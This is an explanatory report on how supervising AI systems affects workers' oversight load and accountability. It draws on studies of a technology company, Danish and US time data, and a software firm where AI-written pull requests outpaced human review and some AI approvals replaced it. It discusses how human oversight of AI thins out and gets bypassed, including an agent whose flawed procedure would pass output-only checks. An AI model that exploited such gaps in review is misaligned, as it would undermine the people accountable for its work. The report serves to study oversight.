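# Workload and accountability when workers supervise AI systems

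## What supervising AI involves and who can be held to account

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work also have to supervise it. An AI system drafts a report, writes software, proposes a decision or reads a medical scan. A person then checks the result, and a person or an organisation is accountable for any errors. Checking takes time, and the people accountable for the work sometimes had little to do with producing it.

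For example, an analyst at a consulting firm might owe a client a report on competitors' prices. She gives the job to an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and can act in other software as well as return text. The agent searches a price database, builds a table and writes an eight-page draft. The analyst reads the draft and rewrites a paragraph, a colleague checks the figures, a manager approves the report, and the client uses it to set its own prices. One figure is wrong because the agent took a rival's price from last year's list, and the analyst, her colleague and the manager all missed the error.

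*Oversight* is the work of instructing an AI system, checking what it produces, correcting it and stopping it when needed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) define it as supervising agents so that people can recognise and deal with the agents' failures. A person's *oversight load* is the time and attention that oversight takes from them in a given period. The analyst, the colleague and the manager each have one. The firm's *review capacity* is the amount of work that its available people can check properly in the same period.

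The manager's formal approval is a *sign-off*, after which the firm sends the report. *Escalation* is when the colleague doubts a figure and passes the report to a pricing specialist instead of deciding on it. In a *substantive review*, the reviewer leaves at least one written comment, which shows engagement but does not prove care. A *silent approval* is a sign-off without any written comment. Substantive reviews and silent approvals are easy to count in software teams, where colleagues can review a proposed change (a *pull request*) before anyone merges it into the product.

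*Accountability* means having to explain a piece of work and bear consequences if it is wrong. *Liability* is the part of accountability that a court or regulator can enforce, often against the organisation rather than the employee. That organisation is the *deployer*, which uses the AI system in its own work, as distinct from the company that built it. *Authority* is the power to change, refuse or stop the work one is accountable for. People who are accountable do not always have it. The colleague may have to explain why he approved the figures even though he had no power to hold the report past its deadline.

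### One error, three questions

When the client finds the wrong price, people at the firm will ask who made the error, who had the means to catch it, and who bears the consequences. They may well treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

The error first appeared in the agent's table, although the analyst's instruction did not say which year's prices she wanted. Some people could have caught it more easily than others. The colleague could open the database but had only twenty minutes. The manager could have stopped the report but had never seen the price list. The analyst had the list and knew the market, but she trusted the table because the last dozen had been right. The client loses sales, the firm may owe compensation, and the manager has to explain why they signed the report.

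The manager's signature on the report shows that the manager could have caught the mistake only if the manager also had the means to check. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, name four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it did, meaningful control over how it works, and the chance to intervene in time. The fourth depends heavily on the other three. Passi and Singh note that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. The manager in the example had the chance to intervene but very little of the knowledge, observation or control needed to use it.

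### Why the load can rise when drafts get cheaper

AI makes writing faster, but it speeds up checking less, or not at all. People also write more when writing takes less time. Suppose the colleague used to check ten reports a week at 30 minutes each, which took 5 hours. With AI, the analysts write thirty reports a week. The drafts are tidier, so he needs only 20 minutes for each, but checking them all takes 10 hours, twice as long as before.

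The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies generally. Load is the number of items multiplied by the checking time per item, so it rises whenever the number of items grows by a larger factor than the checking time shrinks. To stay at 5 hours with thirty reports, the colleague would have to check each one in 10 minutes. If he has 6 hours in the week, he can check eighteen properly. The other twelve have to wait, go to somebody else, or go out after a less thorough check.

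The firm may still benefit overall. If a report that used to take an analyst three hours to write now takes half an hour of instructing and correcting, writing time falls from 30 hours a week to 15 while output triples. The analysts save that time but the colleague works the extra 5 hours, so a firm-wide average would show a gain and hide the colleague's heavier workload.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) applies the same multiplication to scientific publishing. Peer review can filter out bad papers only while the effort of verifying each paper, times the number of papers, stays within what the community can manage. In the formal model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while slow feedback and scarce expertise keep up the cost of verifying the result. Economic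 pressure leads firms in the model to use unverified work rather than wait for the checkers to catch up, and hidden risks accumulate. The paper is theoretical and measures no actual workplace, but its model indicates which of the colleague's options a firm under competitive pressure would probably choose.

Checking time is hard to reduce partly because people check by doing the job again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them at first set out to grade every test by hand and compare their marks with the system's, which saves no time. The participants also came up with faster approaches, such as concentrating on tests with zero or full points, unusual answers, and students whom the system might have failed wrongly. Checking time therefore depends partly on method,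 and an organisation may be able to reduce it by teaching people where to look.

An agent can also reach a plausible result by a bad procedure. In the biology laboratory, researchers gave an agent data on fruit flies and told it to compare the flies' movement with a light on and with the light off. The agent should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, the answer fell within the tolerance the researchers had set, so a check of the output alone would have missed the error. But reading everything an agent did can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

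Checking is only part of oversight. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) divides supervising AI into directing it, evaluating its output and correcting that output. Directing happens before there is anything to check, so a firm that times only its reviews will miss it. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), also about software, counts the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI produced. It cites practitioners who say, based on their impressions rather than timings, that this sometimes takes more effort than the AI saved.

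*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked AI chatbot use to payroll records for 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces. Two years into adoption, they found modest time savings and no significant effect on recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots have lengthened the working week in general. It does not show how people spend those hours, and a chatbot that answers questions gives its user less to supervise than the agents now in daily use at work.

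Few studies have directly observed people overseeing AI in ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. In one small exception, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Langer and Baum (2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant. The researchers start from the observation that oversight tasks can be demanding and often make for poor work.

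### Three older ideas

That last observation dates back at least to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who see human operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, which requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task", because the computer was installed on the grounds that it decides better than the operators who must judge its decisions. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. The graders in the workshops set out to do much the same. Her argument applies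 only partly to office work. The colleague with the price report can stop and open the source, whereas a plant keeps running while the operator thinks, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when not hurried. She also reported that an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulation, though manual control was better on a simple task. Automation can therefore relieve people, particularly when they already have a lot to do.

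The second idea, the *problem of many hands*, comes from political theory. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when so many contribute to it in so many ways. He argued that blaming either the person in charge or the whole group distorts responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the argument to large organisations in general and rejected the usual excuses. "Someone else would have done it" fails because, if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone. Ignorance fails when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because the incentives rewarded speed.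 A manager who triples the number of reports without adding reviewing hours is in roughly that position. Thompson's remedy is to name people in advance whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. He admitted the irony that this creates still more hands, though with more precisely defined duties.

Thompson worried that nobody would end up responsible, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, was concerned with cases in which the wrong person is held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have stayed on. News coverage centred on human error, although the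 control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, American headlines stressed the pilots' confusion, although ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and Airbus had already begun to replace them on that model. Elish does not claim that the operators did everything right, and she does not think the pattern is universal. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its maker. That news broke slowly, after months of inquiry, and the technicians had no way of seeing the fault. Her subject is public blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. A few well-chosen accidents can show that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are.

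### Spreading or concentrating

Thompson's account suggests that the analyst, the colleague, the manager and whoever set the deadline each hold part of the responsibility for the price report, whereas Elish's suggests that the last person to touch it takes all the blame. Responsibility could come to be shared in the way Thompson describes through a *broadening of accountability*, in which more people become answerable for a piece of work, including people who neither made nor requested it. The colleague, for example, became answerable for the prices as soon as he agreed to look at them.

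By contrast, ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* claims that AI tools are concentrating accountability among fewer employees. Its figures do not really establish that. In a 2025 Asana survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and UK, a third had no idea whom to contact when an AI-related issue arose, which looks more like accountability that nobody has assigned than accountability held by a few. Checking can also be spread across many workers while the consequences fall on a few, as when a firm asks five people to check AI-generated work and then punishes only the one who signed it.

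Two empirical questions remain. Does AI increase the workload of the people who supervise it, when their checking and correcting is counted separately from the time others save? And does accountability for the work spread across more people or concentrate on a few?

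## A technology company where AI widened people's jobs

At a US technology company with about 200 employees, AI added to the work of at least some of the people who had to check its output. *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Ranganathan and Ye, 2026) describes how employees there worked faster, took on more kinds of task and spread work over more of the day. The research ran from April to December 2025 and combined on-site observation two days a week, a review of internal messages and more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

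Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley's business school that the researchers began without a hypothesis about whether AI adds or removes work. They published in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026, while the research was still in progress. The article was written for managers and contains no time measurements.

### Designers who write code

People at the company began doing work that used to be done by others. Product managers and designers wrote code, researchers took on engineering tasks, and employees in every department attempted work they would once have outsourced, postponed or avoided. AI filled gaps in their knowledge and gave immediate feedback, so they depended less on colleagues. They described this as "just trying things", but the experiments accumulated until employees were doing work that might earlier have justified hiring someone.

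Ranganathan and Ye found that engineers then spent more time reviewing, correcting and guiding work that colleagues had produced with AI, and only part of this went through formal code review. Engineers also coached colleagues who were "vibe-coding", or building software by describing it to an AI system and largely accepting the code it returns, and finished pull requests that colleagues had left half done. Requests for help often came in chat threads or as quick questions at somebody's desk.

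Suppose a designer wants a new settings page. A year earlier she would have asked an engineer, who would have spent two days building it. Now she has an AI system write the code and opens a pull request the same afternoon. The page looks right on her screen but saves customers' choices in the wrong place, and an engineer needs three hours to find the fault, explain it and rewrite the code. He has still saved more than a day if he would otherwise have built the page himself, but he has lost three hours if the company would otherwise have done without it. At least some of the new work at the company was of the second kind, since people were attempting things they would previously have avoided.

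A manager who counted pull requests and written reviews would see only some of those three hours. The explanation at the designer's desk leaves no record, and neither does the time the engineer needs to get back to his own work. He has also worked on code he neither requested nor started, so colleagues will probably come to him when it breaks. Ranganathan and Ye write about workload rather than accountability, and they do not follow what happened when such code failed.

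### Shorter breaks and more open tasks

Work also spread into time that employees used to have to themselves. Because AI made tasks easy to start, people sent prompts at lunch, in meetings and while they waited for a file to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the system could run while they were away. Typing a prompt felt more like chatting than starting a task, and the habit spread to evenings and early mornings without anyone planning it. Some workers realised only later that their breaks were no longer restful. Someone also had to read the output of each prompt afterwards.

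Employees also kept more tasks going at once. They wrote code by hand while an AI system wrote another version, ran several agents in parallel and, because AI could "handle them" in the background, revived jobs they had put off for months. Many felt they had a partner, but they continually switched attention, often checked outputs and had a growing number of unfinished tasks. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised the pattern in his own work in a blog post with the same title as the article. He often has two or three projects running in parallel and gets a great deal done, but after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

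Willison is one enthusiastic user, but people at the company gave Ye a similar account. While they were prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum and being able to do more. When they looked back over their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. An employer who asks people whether they like the tool may therefore get a much more positive answer than one who asks how their week went.

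### How extra speed becomes the expected speed

Ranganathan and Ye describe these changes as a loop. AI speeds up certain tasks, colleagues notice, and the faster pace comes to seem normal, often without a manager demanding it. People then rely more on AI to keep up, which leads them to attempt a wider range of work. This adds to their total work, so they need to work even faster. In the interview with Counts, Ye said that what had been extra effort becomes standard performance. One engineer had expected to work less but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

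The loop would explain why workers can save time on tasks and still have no more free time. It requires a supply of further work worth doing, which a software company nearly always has because it can build more features. An office that processes a fixed number of payslips has far less room to expand. The evidence for the loop comes from participants' own accounts. Ranganathan and Ye report no measurements comparing how quickly colleagues expected work in April and in December.

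As a remedy they propose an "AI practice", meaning deliberate norms about how people use AI, when they should stop, and how far work should expand because AI makes more of it possible. It has three elements:

- *Intentional pauses* are short breaks in the pace of work. Before a team settles a major decision, for instance, someone has to offer one counterargument and one explicit link to the organisation's goals.
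- *Sequencing* means holding non-urgent updates until a natural break and protecting periods of concentration, so that people do not react to each AI output as it arrives.
- *Human grounding* means keeping time for check-ins and conversation with colleagues, because work with AI can become solitary.

Ranganathan and Ye report no test of the practice. Its three elements are also aimed mainly at the person using AI. Sequencing might spare the engineers some interruptions, but it would not reduce the number of half-finished pull requests they have to deal with. Limiting how much code other departments can submit, or setting aside hours to review it, would address the engineers' load more directly. The general definition of the practice allows such rules, but the three elements do not include them.

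### What one company can show

On-site observation is a good way to find work that nobody records, such as the desk-side coaching, which a survey or log would probably have missed. The study also plausibly explains how something convenient for one worker leaves another with more to oversee.

The study cannot show how large that load was. It had no comparison company, and employees had broad access to AI tools during the study, so its account of work before AI relies largely on interviewees' memories. The employees also used AI voluntarily, and they both wanted to do more and could. Employees whose manager orders them to use AI might have less control over the extra work, or they might do the assigned task and stop. A technology company is also probably unusual in how many of its designers would like to try writing code.

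### Do people work longer hours?

Larger studies have measured working hours, and they disagree. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, examined whether people in occupations more exposed to AI work longer. They used the American Time Use Survey, in which each respondent accounts for one day in 15-minute blocks. Their main sample has 124,385 people between 2004 and 2023 and excludes the technology sector. To measure exposure over the whole period, they had a language model compare descriptions of each occupation's tasks with the text of influential AI patents. For the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they used an existing estimate of how much ChatGPT could help with each occupation's tasks.

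Their results compare an occupation a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking with one three quarters of the way up. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work in the more exposed occupation rose by 3.75 hours relative to the less exposed one, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. Over the full two decades, the difference in work was 2.25 hours a week, or about half that when the researchers looked only at changes within occupations. People spent less time socialising, relaxing and travelling, and about as much time on screens as before. The increase after ChatGPT's release occurred only in occupations whose members had been working fewer than 45 hours a week.

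In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, the full paper on the Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no such increase. They compared survey respondents who used chatbots with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024. Even people who used chatbots every day saw no change in recorded hours or earnings. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week.

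The two studies measured different things. Jiang and colleagues know each person's occupation but not whether that person ever used AI. Anything else that lengthened working hours in exposed occupations in 2023 could look like an effect of ChatGPT, although controls for industry and state rule out some other explanations. An increase of 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of their sample's average working week. That is a lot to attribute to a technology in its first year, when a third of organisations had adopted generative AI, according to a McKinsey survey they cite.

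Humlum and Vestergaard know who used chatbots, so their study is the better evidence on how chatbots affect paid hours. But a salaried employee who sends prompts at lunch or after dinner may add nothing to the recorded hours. Gans describes this problem with a theoretical model in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*. Workers in the model voluntarily spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with identical payroll records can differ in the time worked. A time-diary study would record that extra work, and if it also asked people whether they use AI, it could settle much of the disagreement.

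Neither dataset covers 2025, when people at the technology company were running several agents in parallel.

### What fills the time that AI saves

TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reported that an earlier version of the Danish survey paper put the average time saving at 2.8%, which is about an hour in a 37-hour week. In the 2026 version, 85% of chatbot users said they moved saved time to other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure. That fits what the engineer at the technology company said about working the same amount or more.

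AI also created new work for some of these people. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users reported new workloads, and about 8% had entirely new tasks. The share with new tasks was roughly 17% where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them or provided training. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people to describe these tasks and sorted the answers. About 35% of the AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing usage policies, and most of the rest involved producing content.

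Even in workplaces that promoted chatbots, perhaps one user in twenty had a new task of reviewing AI output or its compliance. This estimate comes from a rough multiplication and probably understates how much checking workers do, because an accountant who has always checked spreadsheets may not think of checking one made by AI as a new task.

Chatbots also created work for some people who had never used them. Overall, 4% of non-users reported new workloads. Among teachers who did not use chatbots, the figure was 10%, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use. Like the engineers, these teachers have more to check because other people use AI. The overall share may be small because people often use AI on work they do alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, found that workers adopted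 Microsoft's Copilot mainly for tasks they could do without coordinating with others.

ActivTrak (2026), a vendor of software that records what employees do on their computers, reported more dramatic figures. It compared the activity of 10,584 users in the 180 days before and after they began using AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145% and on business management tools by 94%, and no category of activity fell. Fortune (2026) repeated the company's conclusion that "AI does not reduce workloads".

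The figures only weakly support that conclusion. ActivTrak states that every category rose by at least 27% but lists collaboration time at only 5%. If all work had taken 27% longer, the working day would have grown by more than two hours. In ActivTrak's wider data, from 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations, the average day shortened by nine minutes between 2023 and 2025, to 8 hours 44 minutes. AI tools accounted for 0.8% of working time, or about four minutes a day, so they are unlikely to have doubled anyone's email. People may also start using AI when they already have more to do. The before-and-after figures include no comparison group to separate these explanations.

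ActivTrak's comparison of users with non-users is somewhat more informative. Daily focus time fell by 9% among AI users and hardly changed among non-users, which is consistent with the constant switching at the technology company. But AI users also had 9% more days in the range of activity that ActivTrak considers healthy. Among all employees, including non-users, the share at risk of burnout fell to 5%, but those who worked on Saturdays put in 4 hours 37 minutes, up from 3 hours 10 minutes. ActivTrak infers all this from computer activity. Its logs do not distinguish an email that somebody wrote from an AI draft that somebody corrected, so they do not measure oversight load. ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in the report's main conclusion, that employers lack visibility into how AI changes work, because it sells that visibility.

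### Who gains, and who counts the supervision

Jiang and colleagues examined who benefits if AI does lengthen working hours, separating occupations where AI mainly makes workers more productive from those where it mainly replaces them. Hours rose most where AI made people more productive, and less where employers had to compete to keep their staff. On one measure of that competition, the increase for a typical step up in AI's usefulness was 2.9 hours a week smaller. When workers are easy to replace or have few other employers to turn to, the gains go mostly to the firm, or to its customers if it faces strong competition. Firms with workforces more exposed to AI had higher returns on assets, while employees in more exposed occupations rated their jobs 0.026 points lower on a five-point scale, a difference too small to reveal much about their working lives.

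Monitoring also appears to lengthen working hours. After 2020, among people whose occupations could move to remote work that year, those in occupations more exposed to AI surveillance technology worked about 2.2 hours a week longer. The researchers found no such effect among the self-employed, who have no employer watching them. This further complicates ActivTrak's evidence, because everyone in its data works under monitoring software.

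None of these measures counts supervision as a separate kind of work. Shemtob, Sarkar and Asanati (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Imperial College London, address this omission in *Human-AI interaction is the new frontier of occupational health*, published in the journal *Occupational Medicine* in January. They expect AI to absorb routine tasks and leave people with work that is harder to manage. Workplace Insight's *Embedding AI into daily tasks can heighten stress* quotes their prediction that roles may shift towards "stewardship, problem-solving, or emotional labour". People who now work independently may have to supervise several AI agents.

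TechRadar's *New report on AI adoption warns workers could face more complex responsibilities* quotes a description of checking and correcting AI errors as "hidden workloads that negate the benefit of automating outsourcing tasks". As evidence, the article cites a 2024 report on AI tools that slowed work down. An employer can make such a workload visible by writing it into the job. At the technology company, that would mean treating the review of other departments' code as part of an engineer's role, allotting hours to it and reducing the engineer's other work.

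Shemtob and her colleagues also warn that because AI is supposed to make work easier, employers may see no reason to raise pay for a role that has become more complex. The Danish records are consistent with this. By the end of 2024, chatbot users who had taken on new AI-related tasks saw no change in earnings relative to comparable non-users. Jiang and colleagues found higher hourly pay in US occupations where AI makes workers more productive, but they could not tell whether the people who received it were the ones checking the AI's work.

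## A software company that doubled its output and its reviewers' load

Ranganathan and Ye observed engineers taking on extra checking that nobody counted. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) were able to count this kind of work using records from a company with several hundred engineers that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure of progress. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

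In *code review*, a colleague reads the changes in a pull request, may comment or ask for corrections, and approves the changes for merging. Reviewers catch some defects and learn about code they did not write. If an AI agent wrote the code and the developer only skimmed it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month between January and April 2025 and more than double that, 44.3, in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

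### How much of the increase came from AI

The developers who took up AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would credit AI with their existing lead. Output can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI. To account for both problems, He et al. used a *staggered difference-in-differences* design, which compares each developer's output before and after they first used AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues who weren't using it.

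Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, a rise of 50%. Colleagues without AI go from 20 to 22 over the same months, a rise of 10%. Dividing 1.5 by 1.1 gives an increase of about 36% attributed to AI. The design is "staggered" because developers start using AI in different months. The comparison largely removes the effect of anything that affects everyone at once, such as the order to double output.

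The main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use. The raw increase, a doubling, is larger because it includes company-wide growth that the study's design cannot attribute to AI.

All this assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same course as their colleagues'. The adopters' output was flat beforehand, which supports the assumption, but a keen developer who started using AI and changed their working habits in the same month would still distort the result. The comparison group was also imperfect, because 36 of the 113 developers who never appeared in the AI tools' logs had opened at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%,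 neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people do not seem to have split their work into smaller ones, though a target that counts pull requests also tempts them to do that. Managers increased their output most, by about 86% after adopting AI, probably because many had written little code before. Like the designers at the other technology company, they gave their colleagues more code to check. None of these figures measures how useful the added code was.

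Developers also seem to have worked somewhat more. They were active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside their usual hours rose from 7% to 11%. After developers adopted AI, the time between their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. Unlike the American time diaries and Danish payroll records, these figures cover the period of AI agents. They probably overstate the increase in work, because someone who opens more pull requests leaves more timestamps even if they work the same number of hours.

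### Twice as many pull requests for each reviewer

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Dividing total pull requests by output per person suggests that the number of active developers also grew by about half. The number of reviewers therefore kept pace with headcount, but each developer was producing more pull requests to review. Hiring more people who both wrote and reviewed code at the new pace would not have closed the gap.

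He and colleagues conclude that the load per reviewer roughly doubled. This load is the number of pull requests per available reviewer, whether or not a person reviewed them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with substantive reviews fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around 50%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

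The growth in volume is measured from January to April 2025, but He and colleagues do not give the months for the starting shares. A different starting month could make the fall look steeper, because the share of merged pull requests with a substantive review had reached about 48% at its peak before the June order. The following example treats all the starting figures as if they came from one period. It applies the company's percentages to 1,000 pull requests and 100 reviewers, growing to 3,100 pull requests and 150 reviewers, and counts one review for each pull request that a person reviewed.

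| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests with a commented human review | 390 | 651 |
| Pull requests with silent approval only | 500 | 1,457 |
| Pull requests without human review | 110 | 992 |
| Pull requests per available reviewer | 10 | 20.7 |
| Human reviews per reviewer | 8.9 | 14.1 |
| Commented reviews per reviewer | 3.9 | 4.3 |
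| Silent approvals per reviewer | 5.0 | 9.7 |

There are twice as many pull requests for each reviewer, but each reviewer looks at only 58% more of them and comments on hardly any more, so nearly all the extra reviews are silent approvals. In the company's records, too, the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. For 39% of pull requests to keep getting comments, each of the 150 reviewers in the example would have to comment on about eight, or the company would need 310 reviewers.

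The counts fit two explanations. The reviewers may have had no more attention to give. Or they may have had less to add, because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the obvious problems or because the change was simple.

The figures also don't show how many more hours people spent on oversight. He and colleagues did not time the reviews, and an approval without comments can follow half an hour of careful reading or a quick glance. The amount of code to review grew faster than the number of pull requests, since the average developer changed 2.4 times as many lines a month. Most reviewers presumably also directed and checked AI systems for their own pull requests, work that review counts leave out.

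Accountability probably changed in two ways. In the example, the average reviewer has approved or commented on 14 pull requests instead of 9 and may have to explain any of them later. But 992 pull requests have no human reviewer, so if one fails, the obvious people to ask are its author and whoever decided it could skip review.

### Whether AI review replaces human review

Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which restored much of the speed it had lost as volume grew. The time within which nine in ten pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge in volume. More of the code was bypassing human reviewers, so a manager who looked only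 at the overall figure might wrongly conclude that people had learned to review faster.

AI-written code does not seem to have been quicker to review. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. The extra time includes waiting, so it does not show that reviewers spent 20% more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code.

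*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) examines whether adding an AI reviewer to human review reduces people's workload on GitHub, the website where much of the world's open-source software is developed. GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. The study followed 689 maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, and compared them with maintainers who had not yet used the tool. After it arrived, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each.

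The reason appears to be that more code came in. Pull requests from people jumped in the first month and later fell below the comparison group's level, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of these accounts were simple rule-based programs, not AI agents. With an AI review, pull requests from people merged slightly faster, but those from automated accounts merged more slowly. Maintainers who expected a busy period may have been more likely to switch the AI reviewer on, which weakens the comparison. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports consistent findings. In its survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI for review, and the results did not support the idea that using it removes the difficulty of a growing review volume.

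The open-source projects and the company differed largely in who made the final decision. In the projects, a human maintainer still had to merge or reject each pull request, so an AI review gave them one more thing to read. The company let some AI approvals stand. An AI reviewer can save people a great deal of work if the organisation accepts its decisions, but the organisation then depends on the AI to find the errors.

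AI reviewing AI is still a minority practice on GitHub. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam, 2026) identified 248,641 pull requests that AI helped both write and review. Only about 45,000 of these, or about 1.6% of the pull requests attributed to AI agents, involved one identifiable AI product reviewing another's work. A product that reviews its own code might miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make, but the study did not test how many defects the reviews catch.

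### What happened to quality

He and colleagues found no sudden decline in quality, even though people were commenting on a smaller share of the code, which could let more defects reach the product. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code), and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, than after merging other pull requests. They seem to have been busier in general, and the 0.5-point difference between the two figures could easily be chance.

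These results are evidence against the idea that less human review quickly leads to a lot of bad code, but they are weaker evidence about slower damage. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the standard for approval has changed, and people revert only the defects they notice. The data don't cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain in two years. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and without the company's bug reports nobody can tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

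The causal evidence is also weaker for review than for output. He and colleagues had no comparable company against which to compare review rates, so they describe the fall in human review without estimating how much of it AI caused. Their comparison of AI-labelled and other pull requests is also a correlation. They regard the company as close to a best case for productivity because it was young, had many new repositories and did not cap spending on its commercial AI tools. After adoption, output rose by 44% in newer repositories but by only 12% in older ones, a result that was not statistically significant. A company with mostly old code might therefore see a smaller increase in output and put less strain on its reviewers.

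For companies that see such growth, He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, as well as targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. The company's measure, the number of merged pull requests, does not show whether anyone read them.

### Review rates in open-source projects

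Human review has held up better elsewhere. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question AI researchers to see whether they understand the work they are responsible for. In support, they examined merged pull requests at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects on GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

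The share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% for those without detectable AI use, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. This gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it seems to come from a relatively small number of prolific people. Review rates were lowest among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, although it stayed higher, at around 40%, in repositories that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts for their volume, so some may use ordinary automation rather than AI.

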